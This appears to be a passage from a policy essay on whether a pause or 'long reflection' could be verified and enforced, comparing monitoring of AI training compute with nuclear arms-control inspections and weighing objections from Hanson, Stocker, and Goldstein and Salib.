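A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but the cooling towers or large chillers they need are unusual for a building of that size. In one test, software that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four sites is a very small sample, but the misses are easy to explain, because a site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of cooling equipment found on hospitals and hotels. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

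Electricity records have the same limitation. Somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, which is few enough to check. But a hundred chips use only about 100 kilowatts, as do millions of ordinary businesses. If inspectors screened two million such customers and wrongly suspected 1 per cent, they would have 20,000 false alarms, and checking activities would lose most of its advantage over screening a population.

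Sales records are more helpful for tracing chips. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but had located the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

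At the speed assumed above, 10,000 H100s would take about ten months to perform 10^26 operations, so a ban at that level is already close to the limit of what a search can verify. A hundred H100s would reach MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 in the same time. This helps explain why MIRI's draft would monitor clusters equivalent to as few as 16 H100s, which would take about five years to reach that ceiling.

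A violator can also divide the work among several sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents, and that in one case the computers synchronised only every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether this can keep up with training in a single building. Because every site needs chips, Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking them. If inspectors reliably tracked all new chips, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, at the start, and the hidden stock would shrink as chips wore out.

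### Chips compared with nuclear material

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) examined how well nuclear verification had worked. The strongest widely used system of each kind had no known major failures, though weaker predecessors had missed secret programmes. These systems were IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol, American–Russian missile inspections and the seismic network that detects nuclear tests. Baker concluded that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of checking large-scale AI training would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed.

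That record is encouraging, but it is based on only a few known attempts at serious cheating and would not include undetected failures. Baker's conclusion also applies only to training on thousands of specialised chips. It depends on first developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and setting up an initial system, however incomplete, that governments could quickly expand.

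Chips resemble uranium in ways that help verification. They are expensive, few companies can make them, and inspectors can count them. They are also separate units that can carry serial numbers, so they are easier to account for than plutonium dissolved in a tank. But they are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at borders cannot detect smuggled chips.

The larger difference is that computation leaves no lasting physical trace. In North Korea, inspectors could use traces of americium to estimate when plutonium had been separated years earlier. A chip used in a forbidden training run last year looks the same as one used to forecast the weather, so inspectors have to record what chips do while they are running. If Iran readmitted inspectors, they could at least weigh its uranium again, but inspectors who returned to a data centre after a year's absence could only count the chips again.

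A trained model is also harder to control than plutonium, because copying it leaves no gap in the accounts, as a theft of plutonium would. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Inspectors could never confirm that a country had destroyed its last copy, so verification has to prevent the training. Even that may not be enough if a capable model already exists. Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original effort, according to research that Ansari cites. MIRI's draft therefore sets a separate ceiling for fine-tuning, at one-tenth of the main limit.

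The checks are also harder because the same chips have lawful uses, such as chatbots, drug research and climate models, and their owners include armies and intelligence agencies. Software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work. If a provider ran 100,000 jobs a month, software with a 5 per cent error rate would misclassify 5,000 of them.

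More generally, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) object in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that arms-control inspectors rely on physical measurements any trained expert can repeat, while no similar measurement shows in advance whether an AI system will do harm. This is a serious problem for a treaty that permits only safe models, but less so for a simple ceiling on training, because inspectors would only have to count operations. Whoever chooses the ceiling would still have to predict harm, since, as Baker and colleagues concede, even a perfectly verified limit may fail to address the danger.

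### A threshold that keeps falling

A ceiling can also go out of date. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the number needed for a given performance in language models had halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain each year, and their range extended to about fivefold. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, then after t years

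operations needed = original number / g^t

The table starts from 10^26 operations and also gives the time that 100 H100s would take, the number that fits in a shipping container.

| Years later | Needed at 3-fold a year | Time on 100 chips | Needed at 6-fold a year | Time on 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 79 years | 10^26 | 79 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 9 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2 years |
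| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 4 months | 1.3 × 10^22 | 4 days |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10^21 | 12 hours | 1.7 × 10^18 | 41 seconds |

After ten years, a single chip could finish the run in seven weeks at the slower rate, or in little more than an hour at the faster one. Nobody knows whether either rate could last that long, and some of the gains may work only in very large models. But after five years of threefold gains, a site indistinguishable from an ordinary business in satellite images could complete the run.

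Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts lower the ceiling whenever a model matches an earlier one's test results with fewer operations. This keeps the rule up to date but extends it to many more machines. Harack and colleagues point out that the most powerful consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Millions of people own such cards for playing games. A ceiling low enough to cover them would mean inspecting private homes. Bostrom's case for watching everyone would then apply to AI almost as it does to his device made of glass, metal and a battery.

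Supporters of a pause can reply that the pause itself would slow these gains. Researchers test new methods by training models, so a ceiling would rule out their largest experiments and remove much of the commercial reward. This seems right, though companies running permitted models would still want to make them cheaper. Koopmanschap and Barten leave calculating how much restrictions such as research bans would slow the fall in computing requirements to future work. If a pause cut the gain to 20 per cent a year, the same result would need 1.6 × 10^25 operations after ten years, a manageable change. After a century it would need only 1.2 × 10^18, slightly less than after ten years of sixfold annual gains.

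Governments could also restrict AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that developers submit the code for training on monitored computers, so that inspectors can look for forbidden new methods. A violator might still develop a method in a small secret data centre, but would have to expose it to inspection to use it in a large monitored one. This safeguard weakens as methods become more efficient, because a sufficiently efficient method would not need the large data centre. Ideas are also harder to count than chips, and enforcing a ban on them would mean paying closer attention to what particular scientists read, write and discuss.

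A halt to chip production would probably last longer than a fixed ceiling. Koopmanschap and Barten think it is feasible today because few factories would have to stop, and a secret factory could not yet make leading AI chips. But the halt would have to cover other powerful processors as efficiency improved, so it would disrupt ordinary computing more each decade.

### What governments and companies have accepted

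Existing rules require much less than any of these proposals. According to Ansari, the European Union places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The United States introduced reporting requirements in 2023 but revoked the order behind them in January 2025, and Britain relies on voluntary testing. All three have depended on companies' own figures, and none has an independent technical means of checking them. American export controls restrict who can buy advanced chips, but they do not show what a buyer computes.

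By late 2026, companies had also accepted voluntary accords and promised to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories, and the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on AI. The evaluators could bring useful experience of protecting secrets during inspections. But a company's invitation gives them no right to enter undeclared buildings or a rival country's data centres. No treaty yet requires governments to declare their chips to each other or limits how much training they may do, so foreign inspectors would have no declared inventory or training limit to verify.

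Baker considers it normal for verification to start modestly, because each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one. AI verification may have less time to improve. The IAEA took 38 years to get from its first safeguards to the Additional Protocol, but Ansari estimates that chip-making could become too widespread for hardware controls between 2032 and 2036.

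## What the cases imply for enforcing a period of reflection

Governments have tried eight of the nine kinds of monitoring compared here. The ninth, for AI training, is still mostly proposals. The last column gives the main failure in each case: monitors missed something, monitors lacked access, governments did not believe them, or nobody enforced the rule after monitors reported a breach.

| Case | What monitors check | Signature | Chokepoint | Sites | What failed |
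|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Declared nuclear material | Radiation, weight | Enrichment and reprocessing plants | Over 1,400 | Detection of undeclared work |
| Iraq | A hidden nuclear programme | Uranium particles, huge power supplies | Uranium, enrichment equipment | Four places before 1991, then anywhere | Detection before 1991, belief in 2003 |
| North Korea | Plutonium production | Isotope ratios | Reprocessing plant | Five frozen plants | Enforcement |
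| Iran | Uranium enrichment | Gamma rays, uranium particles | Centrifuge parts, uranium ore | A few plants, workshops and mills | Access |
| Test ban | Nuclear explosions | Ground motion, xenon | None used | Anywhere | Detection of very small or muffled tests |
| Open Skies | Military equipment in the open | Shape from the air | None used | Anywhere in member states | Access, once Russia and the United States left |
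| Chemical and missile inspections | Nerve agents; missiles and warheads | Chemical traces; size, neutrons | Listed chemicals; missiles | Any location; listed bases | Access, since nobody used challenge inspections |
| Biological weapons ban | Nothing routinely | Bulk purchases, outbreaks | Growth medium, for large programmes | Thousands in the United States alone | Detection and access |
| AI training | Large training runs | Power use, heat | Advanced chips | 335 to 1,325 large data centres | Untested |

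Better instruments would have helped in Iraq before 1991, and they would help with very small nuclear tests. They would have changed much less in North Korea, where the evidence was good within months, or in Iran, where inspectors could measure each breach until the government shut them out.

The clearest successes were the eight-year monitoring of North Korea's frozen plants, the American–Russian missile inspections, and the monitoring of Iran's enrichment from 2016 to early 2021. In all three, inspectors knew where to go and had a simple question to answer, such as whether a plant was running or how many warheads a missile carried. Their presence was routine, so nobody had to make an accusation to get them in. In return, the host got oil, relief from sanctions or a look at the other side's missiles. When that exchange broke down, the monitoring ended within weeks in North Korea and within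 three years in Iran.

The technology also matters. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on what arms control can teach AI governance, contrasts missile silos, which are large, fixed and fairly easy to recognise, with biotechnology fermenters, whose lawful and forbidden uses look alike. It places AI data centres between the two because they are conspicuous industrial sites but can serve researchers, businesses and armies at once.

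Monitoring also has to leave enough time to respond. Iran's breakout time fell from about a year under the deal to a week or two by 2024, so equally good inspections would have been far less useful by then.

### Three kinds of restraint

Some steps that a reflection period might forbid are large and rare. Training a superintelligence and settling other star systems are the usual examples, and both currently fit the arms-control model fairly well. Accelerating a 1,000-tonne ship to a tenth of the speed of light would take at least 4.5 × 10^20 joules, about three-quarters of the energy humanity uses in a year. Nobody could prepare that in secret, and the launch itself would also be visible.

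Neither activity will necessarily stay large. The computing needed for a given AI model keeps falling. A one-gram probe at the same speed would carry only about 126,000 kilowatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly what a dozen American homes use in a year, although a real launcher would waste much more than that. If engineers learned to fit everything needed to start a settlement into a gram, inspectors would lose their main advantage.

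A ban on space settlement would also have to separate forbidden spacecraft from permitted ones. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem in 1978 and 1979, when they discussed banning anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a craft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. A rule against leaving the solar system would be easier to check than a rule against dangerous spacecraft.

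Work on dangerous germs needs little space and uses widely available equipment, so arms-control verification is a poor model for monitoring it. A long reflection could also tolerate very little risk. If 10,000 laboratories could each make a germ capable of ending civilisation, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of releasing it in a given year, the combined risk would be about 1 per cent a year, and the chance of getting through a century would be only 37 per cent. Besides monitoring DNA synthesis, governments could improve vaccines and ventilation so that an outbreak did less harm. If those measures were not enough, governments would have to choose between accepting the risk and watching the people who could cause it.

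The hardest changes to restrain are diffuse ones in culture, politics and human nature. A religious or political movement with 1 per cent of the world's population would make up half of humanity after about 460 years if its numbers grew by one percentage point a year more than everyone else's. Nobody would have done anything that an inspector could report, but the population doing the reflecting would have become very different. MacAskill raised a related worry in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), suggesting that the world might need rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Enforcing such rules could mean controlling births and migration, whereas Bostrom's Panopticon, though intrusive, would look for preparations for mass destruction.

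Some activities fall between these kinds. Inspectors could count and visit clinics that edited the genes of embryos. But each edit might be a small medical improvement that parents badly wanted, and only many edits together would change human nature. Inspectors could enforce a limit on such editing, but somebody would first have to decide which edits counted as medicine.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argues that diffuse changes make the whole project unworkable. He first observes that people's small choices are correlated, which is hard to dispute. Many people change their habits at about the same time, and what they do affects what others expect and want.

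He then claims that within a few decades such choices often add up to changes so broad and deep that reversing them would be enormously expensive, even if possible in principle. Change that is irreversible in this practical sense is common, and the spread of the car is a fair example. A country could go back to living without cars, but it would have to rebuild its suburbs, move its shops and relocate millions of jobs.

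If so, a society that wanted to avoid all irreversible change for centuries would have to prevent much of ordinary life from developing. Hanson thinks this would take far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a few exceptional dangers such as nuclear war or pandemics, and that such coordination would deserve to be called world government. Given his premises, this seems right. The inspectors' experience in Iraq and North Korea would not help them prevent ordinary changes such as a language dying out or a city spreading.

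Hanson also expects the pause to change the people who live under it. After generations in a static world devoted to discussing values, many would come to regard that world as proper, perhaps even ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could block that indefinitely, making the pause permanent without humanity ever having decided that it should be.

He does allow that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, to think about especially important decisions. Ord says this is much closer to what he had in mind. In a comment on Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), he calls the proposal Hanson attacks a "straw man", because neither he nor MacAskill ever suggested banning all new technology until the reflection ended. They would delay only radical steps such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, and society could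 adopt each one if it judged the risk low enough.

How well this reply works depends on what counts as irreversible. With enough money and effort, people could undo almost anything short of extinction, so a strict definition covers few things. These might include extinction itself, a self-copying probe that nobody can catch, and a superintelligence that nobody can switch off. Several of these need large facilities, at least for now, and inspectors could look for them without a world government. Hanson's inference from ordinary change to total control therefore fails if "irreversible" is defined strictly.

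But the advocates' lists of irreversible actions are longer than that. Goldstein and Salib's *Liberalism Forever* quotes a passage in which MacAskill's examples include "locking in values". A government could do this through schools, courts and police, without any forbidden equipment for inspectors to find. A period of reflection would either have to leave such dangers to ordinary politics or need much of the intrusive coordination that Hanson describes.

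Leaving them to politics may be reasonable, but it is risky. Dai thinks people are bad at philosophy and misjudge how bad they are, so the process could go wrong early, or humanity could end it too soon out of collective overconfidence. Ord replies that such traps would probably develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. Both views have some historical support, since societies have abandoned slavery but have also held cruel beliefs for thousands of years. A narrow ban would preserve the chance to correct mistakes, but it could not make anyone correct them.

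### Stocker and the temptation to go first

Even if only a few steps are forbidden, somebody may be tempted to take one. Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that if the first group to settle the galaxy could gain more than it expected to gain by waiting, breaking the pause would be selfishly rational. He compares this to the Allies' reasons for building an atomic bomb before the Axis powers could. Once everyone understood the temptation, each party would expect others to give in, which would make waiting even less attractive. He concludes that nobody could expect the reflection to be completed unless authoritarian institutions stopped people from acting in their own interest.

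A simple model helps to show when this follows. Let a completed reflection be worth V to some party, and let taking the forbidden step first be worth B. Count it as zero if somebody else goes first, or if the party tries and others stop it. If the party sees a chance q that everyone else will wait, and a chance s that others would stop its own attempt, it does better to wait when

qV > (1 − s)B

With V = 1 and B = 0.8, and nobody to stop an attempt, the party should wait if it is more than 80 per cent confident that the others will wait too. The pause can therefore hold if everyone starts out trusting the others, and unravel if they do not. If monitors and governments would stop three attempts in four, 20 per cent confidence is enough.

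Stocker's conclusion is unavoidable only if some party values going first more than a completed reflection, which is quite possible. With B = 3 and q = 0.9, waiting would be worthwhile for that party only if others stopped more than 70 per cent of its attempts to go first. Detecting the attempts afterwards would not count. Daley raises the same difficulty about AI, arguing that a country that expects a lasting monopoly has little reason to accept monitoring that would warn its rivals.

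Whether stopping such attempts requires authoritarian institutions depends on who could make them. If an attempt requires a noticeable share of a country's industry, the authorities only have to restrain some governments and large companies. If anyone can make one at home, Stocker is probably right that authoritarian institutions would be needed.

His objection about the order of events is harder to answer. He thinks that removing the danger of nuclear war might take a world government, or one power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, but the reflection is meant to consider questions like whether to create either. He also doubts that 500 generations would sacrifice their own interests for remote descendants. People might be more patient if they lived long enough to see the reflection end, but extending lives that far is another decision the reflection is supposed to examine first.

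Ord concedes that eliminating every danger before reflecting is a simplification. Humanity would have to begin reflecting with some dangers still present and some large political choices already made. At most, it could prefer arrangements that later generations can undo, which favours limited inspection rights over a world government.

### Whether a pause could be liberal

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), the philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib argue that markets under democratic government are the best institutions even for the far future. Part of their case is that voters can correct errors without knowing the best policy in advance, as long as they can tell that things are going badly and remove the government. Goldstein and Salib call the long reflection "faint-heartedly liberal", meaning that it sounds liberal in the abstract but may become illiberal in practice.

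Their main reason is economic growth. At 3 per cent a year, the world economy would be over 360 times larger after 200 years, and growth on that scale brings radical change. They infer that a 200-year period of reflection meant to prepare for such change would first have to block even modest growth. They also wonder whether it would require bans on AI development and space settlement.

The inference is too strong when applied to Ord's version, because most of the economy could keep growing while a few activities remained forbidden. Liberal states already forbid private citizens to own plutonium, and Goldstein and Salib themselves want governments to correct externalities, which are harms that a transaction imposes on outsiders. A ban on building superintelligence would be the same kind of policy, though far more expensive.

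Economic growth, however, makes monitoring harder. A forbidden project that would cost 1 per cent of world output today would cost less than 0.003 per cent after two centuries of 3 per cent growth, even if the project itself became no cheaper. It would then be about as affordable as a $3 billion project is now. Even at 0.1 per cent growth a year, the economy would be about 22,000 times larger after ten thousand years. A system that relied on the forbidden step being large and rare would therefore have to keep finding new chokepoints, or society would eventually have to stop growing in the relevant ways.

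The two sides also disagree about how much would be lost by waiting to use resources in space. Goldstein and Salib would hand out property rights to those resources, perhaps even to whoever arrives first, and let trade move them to the people who value them most. They point out that more of the universe passes out of reach with every year of delay. Ord has calculated that it would take up to millions of years of delay for humanity to lose an appreciable fraction of its future. If he is right, a pause of a few thousand years would waste very little of that future, but people alive during the pause would still lose whatever they might have gained from space.

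Goldstein and Salib consider a gentler reading, on which liberal societies have already been reflecting for centuries through elections, markets and public argument, and ask what new process the advocates are proposing. Ord's answer, in effect, is that he isn't proposing one. He wants the messy process of philosophy, politics, civil society and religion to continue, and he worries that formalising it could make people more likely to get stuck. He would add only a prohibition on a few steps that could end the process early. On this view, the institution enforcing this prohibition would be almost the only distinctive one the reflection needed, and the reflection would depend on how long that institution lasted.

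### How long a system of restraint could last

If a system has a constant yearly chance h of collapsing, its chance of surviving n years is (1 − h)^n. At 0.5 per cent a year, its chance of surviving a century is 61 per cent, but its chance of surviving a millennium is under 1 per cent. At 2 per cent a year, its chance of surviving a century is 13 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, the system would need a yearly risk of about 1 in 9,500.

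The record of actual agreements is much worse than that.

| Agreement | In operation | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring in Iran | 2016–2021 | 5 | Iran ended it |
| Agreed Framework with North Korea | 1994–2002 | 8 | Collapsed |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 15 | Expired |
| Open Skies with both Russia and the United States | 2002–2020 | 19 | The United States left |
| 1972 treaty limiting missile defences | 1972–2002 | 30 | The United States left |
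| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | 31 | The United States left, accusing Russia of cheating |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Since 1997 | 29 | Still in force |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | 51 | Still in force, without inspectors |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Since 1970 | 56 | Still in force, after one departure |

These nine arrangements operated for about 244 years in total, and six of them ended, a rate of roughly 2.5 per cent a year. A system with that yearly risk of ending would have about an 8 per cent chance of lasting a century.

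The sample is small, and a different choice of treaties would change the answer. An 1817 agreement limiting British and American warships on the Great Lakes is still in force, and so is the Antarctic Treaty, which since 1961 has banned military activity on the continent and let members inspect each other's stations. Including both would lower the rate to about 1.2 per cent and raise the chance of lasting a century to 31 per cent. But neither has had to stop a government from doing something it badly wanted to do, as a reflection period might have to.

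Members have spent roughly 9,000 country-years in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. The rate of departure is therefore very low for each member, but for the treaty as a whole it is about 1.8 per cent a year, or one departure in 56 years. The rate for the whole treaty matters for a ban on an irreversible step because such a ban, unlike a treaty against the spread of weapons, may not survive the loss of one member.

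The arithmetic assumes a constant annual risk, but the risk might fall as people grew used to the ban, or rise as they forgot the reasons for it. A collapse also might not lead to disaster, because governments could rebuild the system before anybody finished the forbidden step. If the system had a 2 per cent chance of breaking down each year, but only one breakdown in ten led to disaster, the annual risk of disaster would be 0.2 per cent. The chance of avoiding disaster would then be 82 per cent over a century and 14 per cent over a millennium. This favours measures that lengthen the breakout time, such as dismantling factories instead of sealing them.

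Shortening the reflection would help much more. Stocker considers whether computers could do the reflecting. He cites estimates that all human thought so far amounts to about 10^36 operations and that a planet-sized computer could perform 10^42 a second. Even if more computation were enough to answer moral questions, which he doubts, somebody would have to build the machine first, and the same dangers would arise in the meantime.

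Goldstein and Salib add a political difficulty, which arises if a superintelligent AI reaches conclusions that most people reject. Society could force everyone to obey them, which would be illiberal, or let the AI argue its case like any other participant, in which case it might persuade few people. Ord does not want this shortcut anyway, because he intended the reflection to come before superintelligence. He would ideally give it thousands of years, far longer than any agreement in the table has lasted.

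### Who would enforce the ban

None of the inspectors in these cases could compel a government to do anything. The IAEA has cameras, seals and a few hundred inspectors, but no police or soldiers. This limits the harm it can do, because an agency that cannot arrest anyone would be hard to use for tyranny. It also means that somebody else has to supply the force when a state refuses to comply.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda, leaves open how the world could avoid authoritarianism after surviving the arrival of advanced AI, and how little intervention in other countries would be enough to keep the world stable. It suggests that if an American national project succeeded, future superintelligent AI could answer the second question. During a reflection period that forbade superintelligence, people would have to answer it without that help.

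Giving all the force to one body would be the most reliable way to enforce a period of reflection, and the most dangerous. Goldstein and Salib point out that a well-known argument that permanent value lock-in is possible assumes a "dominant institution", one with uncontested military and economic power. No such institution has ever existed. But a body that could reliably stop the United States or China from taking a forbidden step would come close to being one, and whoever captured it could make their values permanent.

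The alternative is to keep detection and enforcement separate, as arms control has mostly done. This approach is weaker because it works only if each of several steps succeeds. If monitors detect 90 per cent of violations, governments agree to act on 60 per cent of those, and half of their actions succeed in time, the system stops only 27 per cent of violations. Raising detection to 99 per cent would increase this to about 30 per cent, while raising the chance of agreement to 90 per cent would increase it to about 40 per cent. These figures are invented, but a system like this would gain more from a quicker political response than from better sensors.

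Separation also does little to protect a state that obeys the rules. In 2003 the governments that invaded Iraq overrode the inspectors, who had the evidence. A treaty could forbid the use of force unless the monitors had first confirmed a violation. That would have ruled out the invasion if the United States had respected it, but a real violator could then protect itself by keeping the monitors out. The treaty would need to treat a long refusal of access as a violation, even though a state might refuse for other reasons, such as Iran's fear of helping its enemies choose targets.

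A veto can also block the body that decides on a response. The Iran deal avoided this by providing that a complaint from any party would restore United Nations sanctions after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. Russia and China called this invalid, and Iran still kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. Automatic penalties can overcome a deadlock, but they cannot make a determined government give in. Daley recommends agreeing in advance on graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or the loss of market access, so that governments have other options before they consider force.

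States could instead check each other directly, as the United States and Russia did with missiles. No central agency would hold all the information, and each party would trust its own inspectors. The method suits small groups, since nine states form 36 pairs but 190 form nearly 18,000. Most countries would therefore have to rely on shared data, as they do for nuclear tests. Mutual checking would also fail if the strongest states agreed to break the ban together. And if one state broke the ban, a rival that responded by breaking it too, as it can with missiles, would only make matters worse.

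A sunset clause, which ends an agreement on a fixed date unless the parties renew it, addresses Hanson's worry that a small group could keep the pause going for ever. But the ban could collapse at each renewal. If the parties voted every 25 years and had a 90 per cent chance of renewing each time, the ban would have a 66 per cent chance of surviving four votes but only a 1.5 per cent chance of surviving forty. A better compromise might be to let the ban continue by default while the enforcers' powers expired unless a majority renewed them. Later generations could then end the ban by an ordinary majority, without having to overthrow the enforcers.

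Monitors would need limits on data as well as on power, partly because people who feel watched argue less freely. Daley proposes a standard called filterability, under which monitoring equipment should separate the information needed to check compliance with the treaty from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. Daley admits that nobody knows whether this would work for AI computing against a hostile state, and that the standard could not restrict what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

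Without such limits, Daley expects a vicious circle. A country that fears spying restricts access, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand stricter checks, and stricter checks increase the fear of spying. Better analysis can make this worse, because a country has to consider what rivals might learn from stored data with future tools.

Over centuries, that is a strong reason to delete old data. But inspectors also need old records, as they found in North Korea when they tried to reconstruct a reactor's history. To meet both needs, each country could keep its own detailed records while the monitors kept only a cryptographic commitment, the kind of short code proposed for AI training. In a dispute, the country could open the relevant file and the monitors could use the code to confirm that nobody had altered it. The parties would have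 to replace the codes from time to time, before computers became powerful enough to produce a false file that matched an old code.
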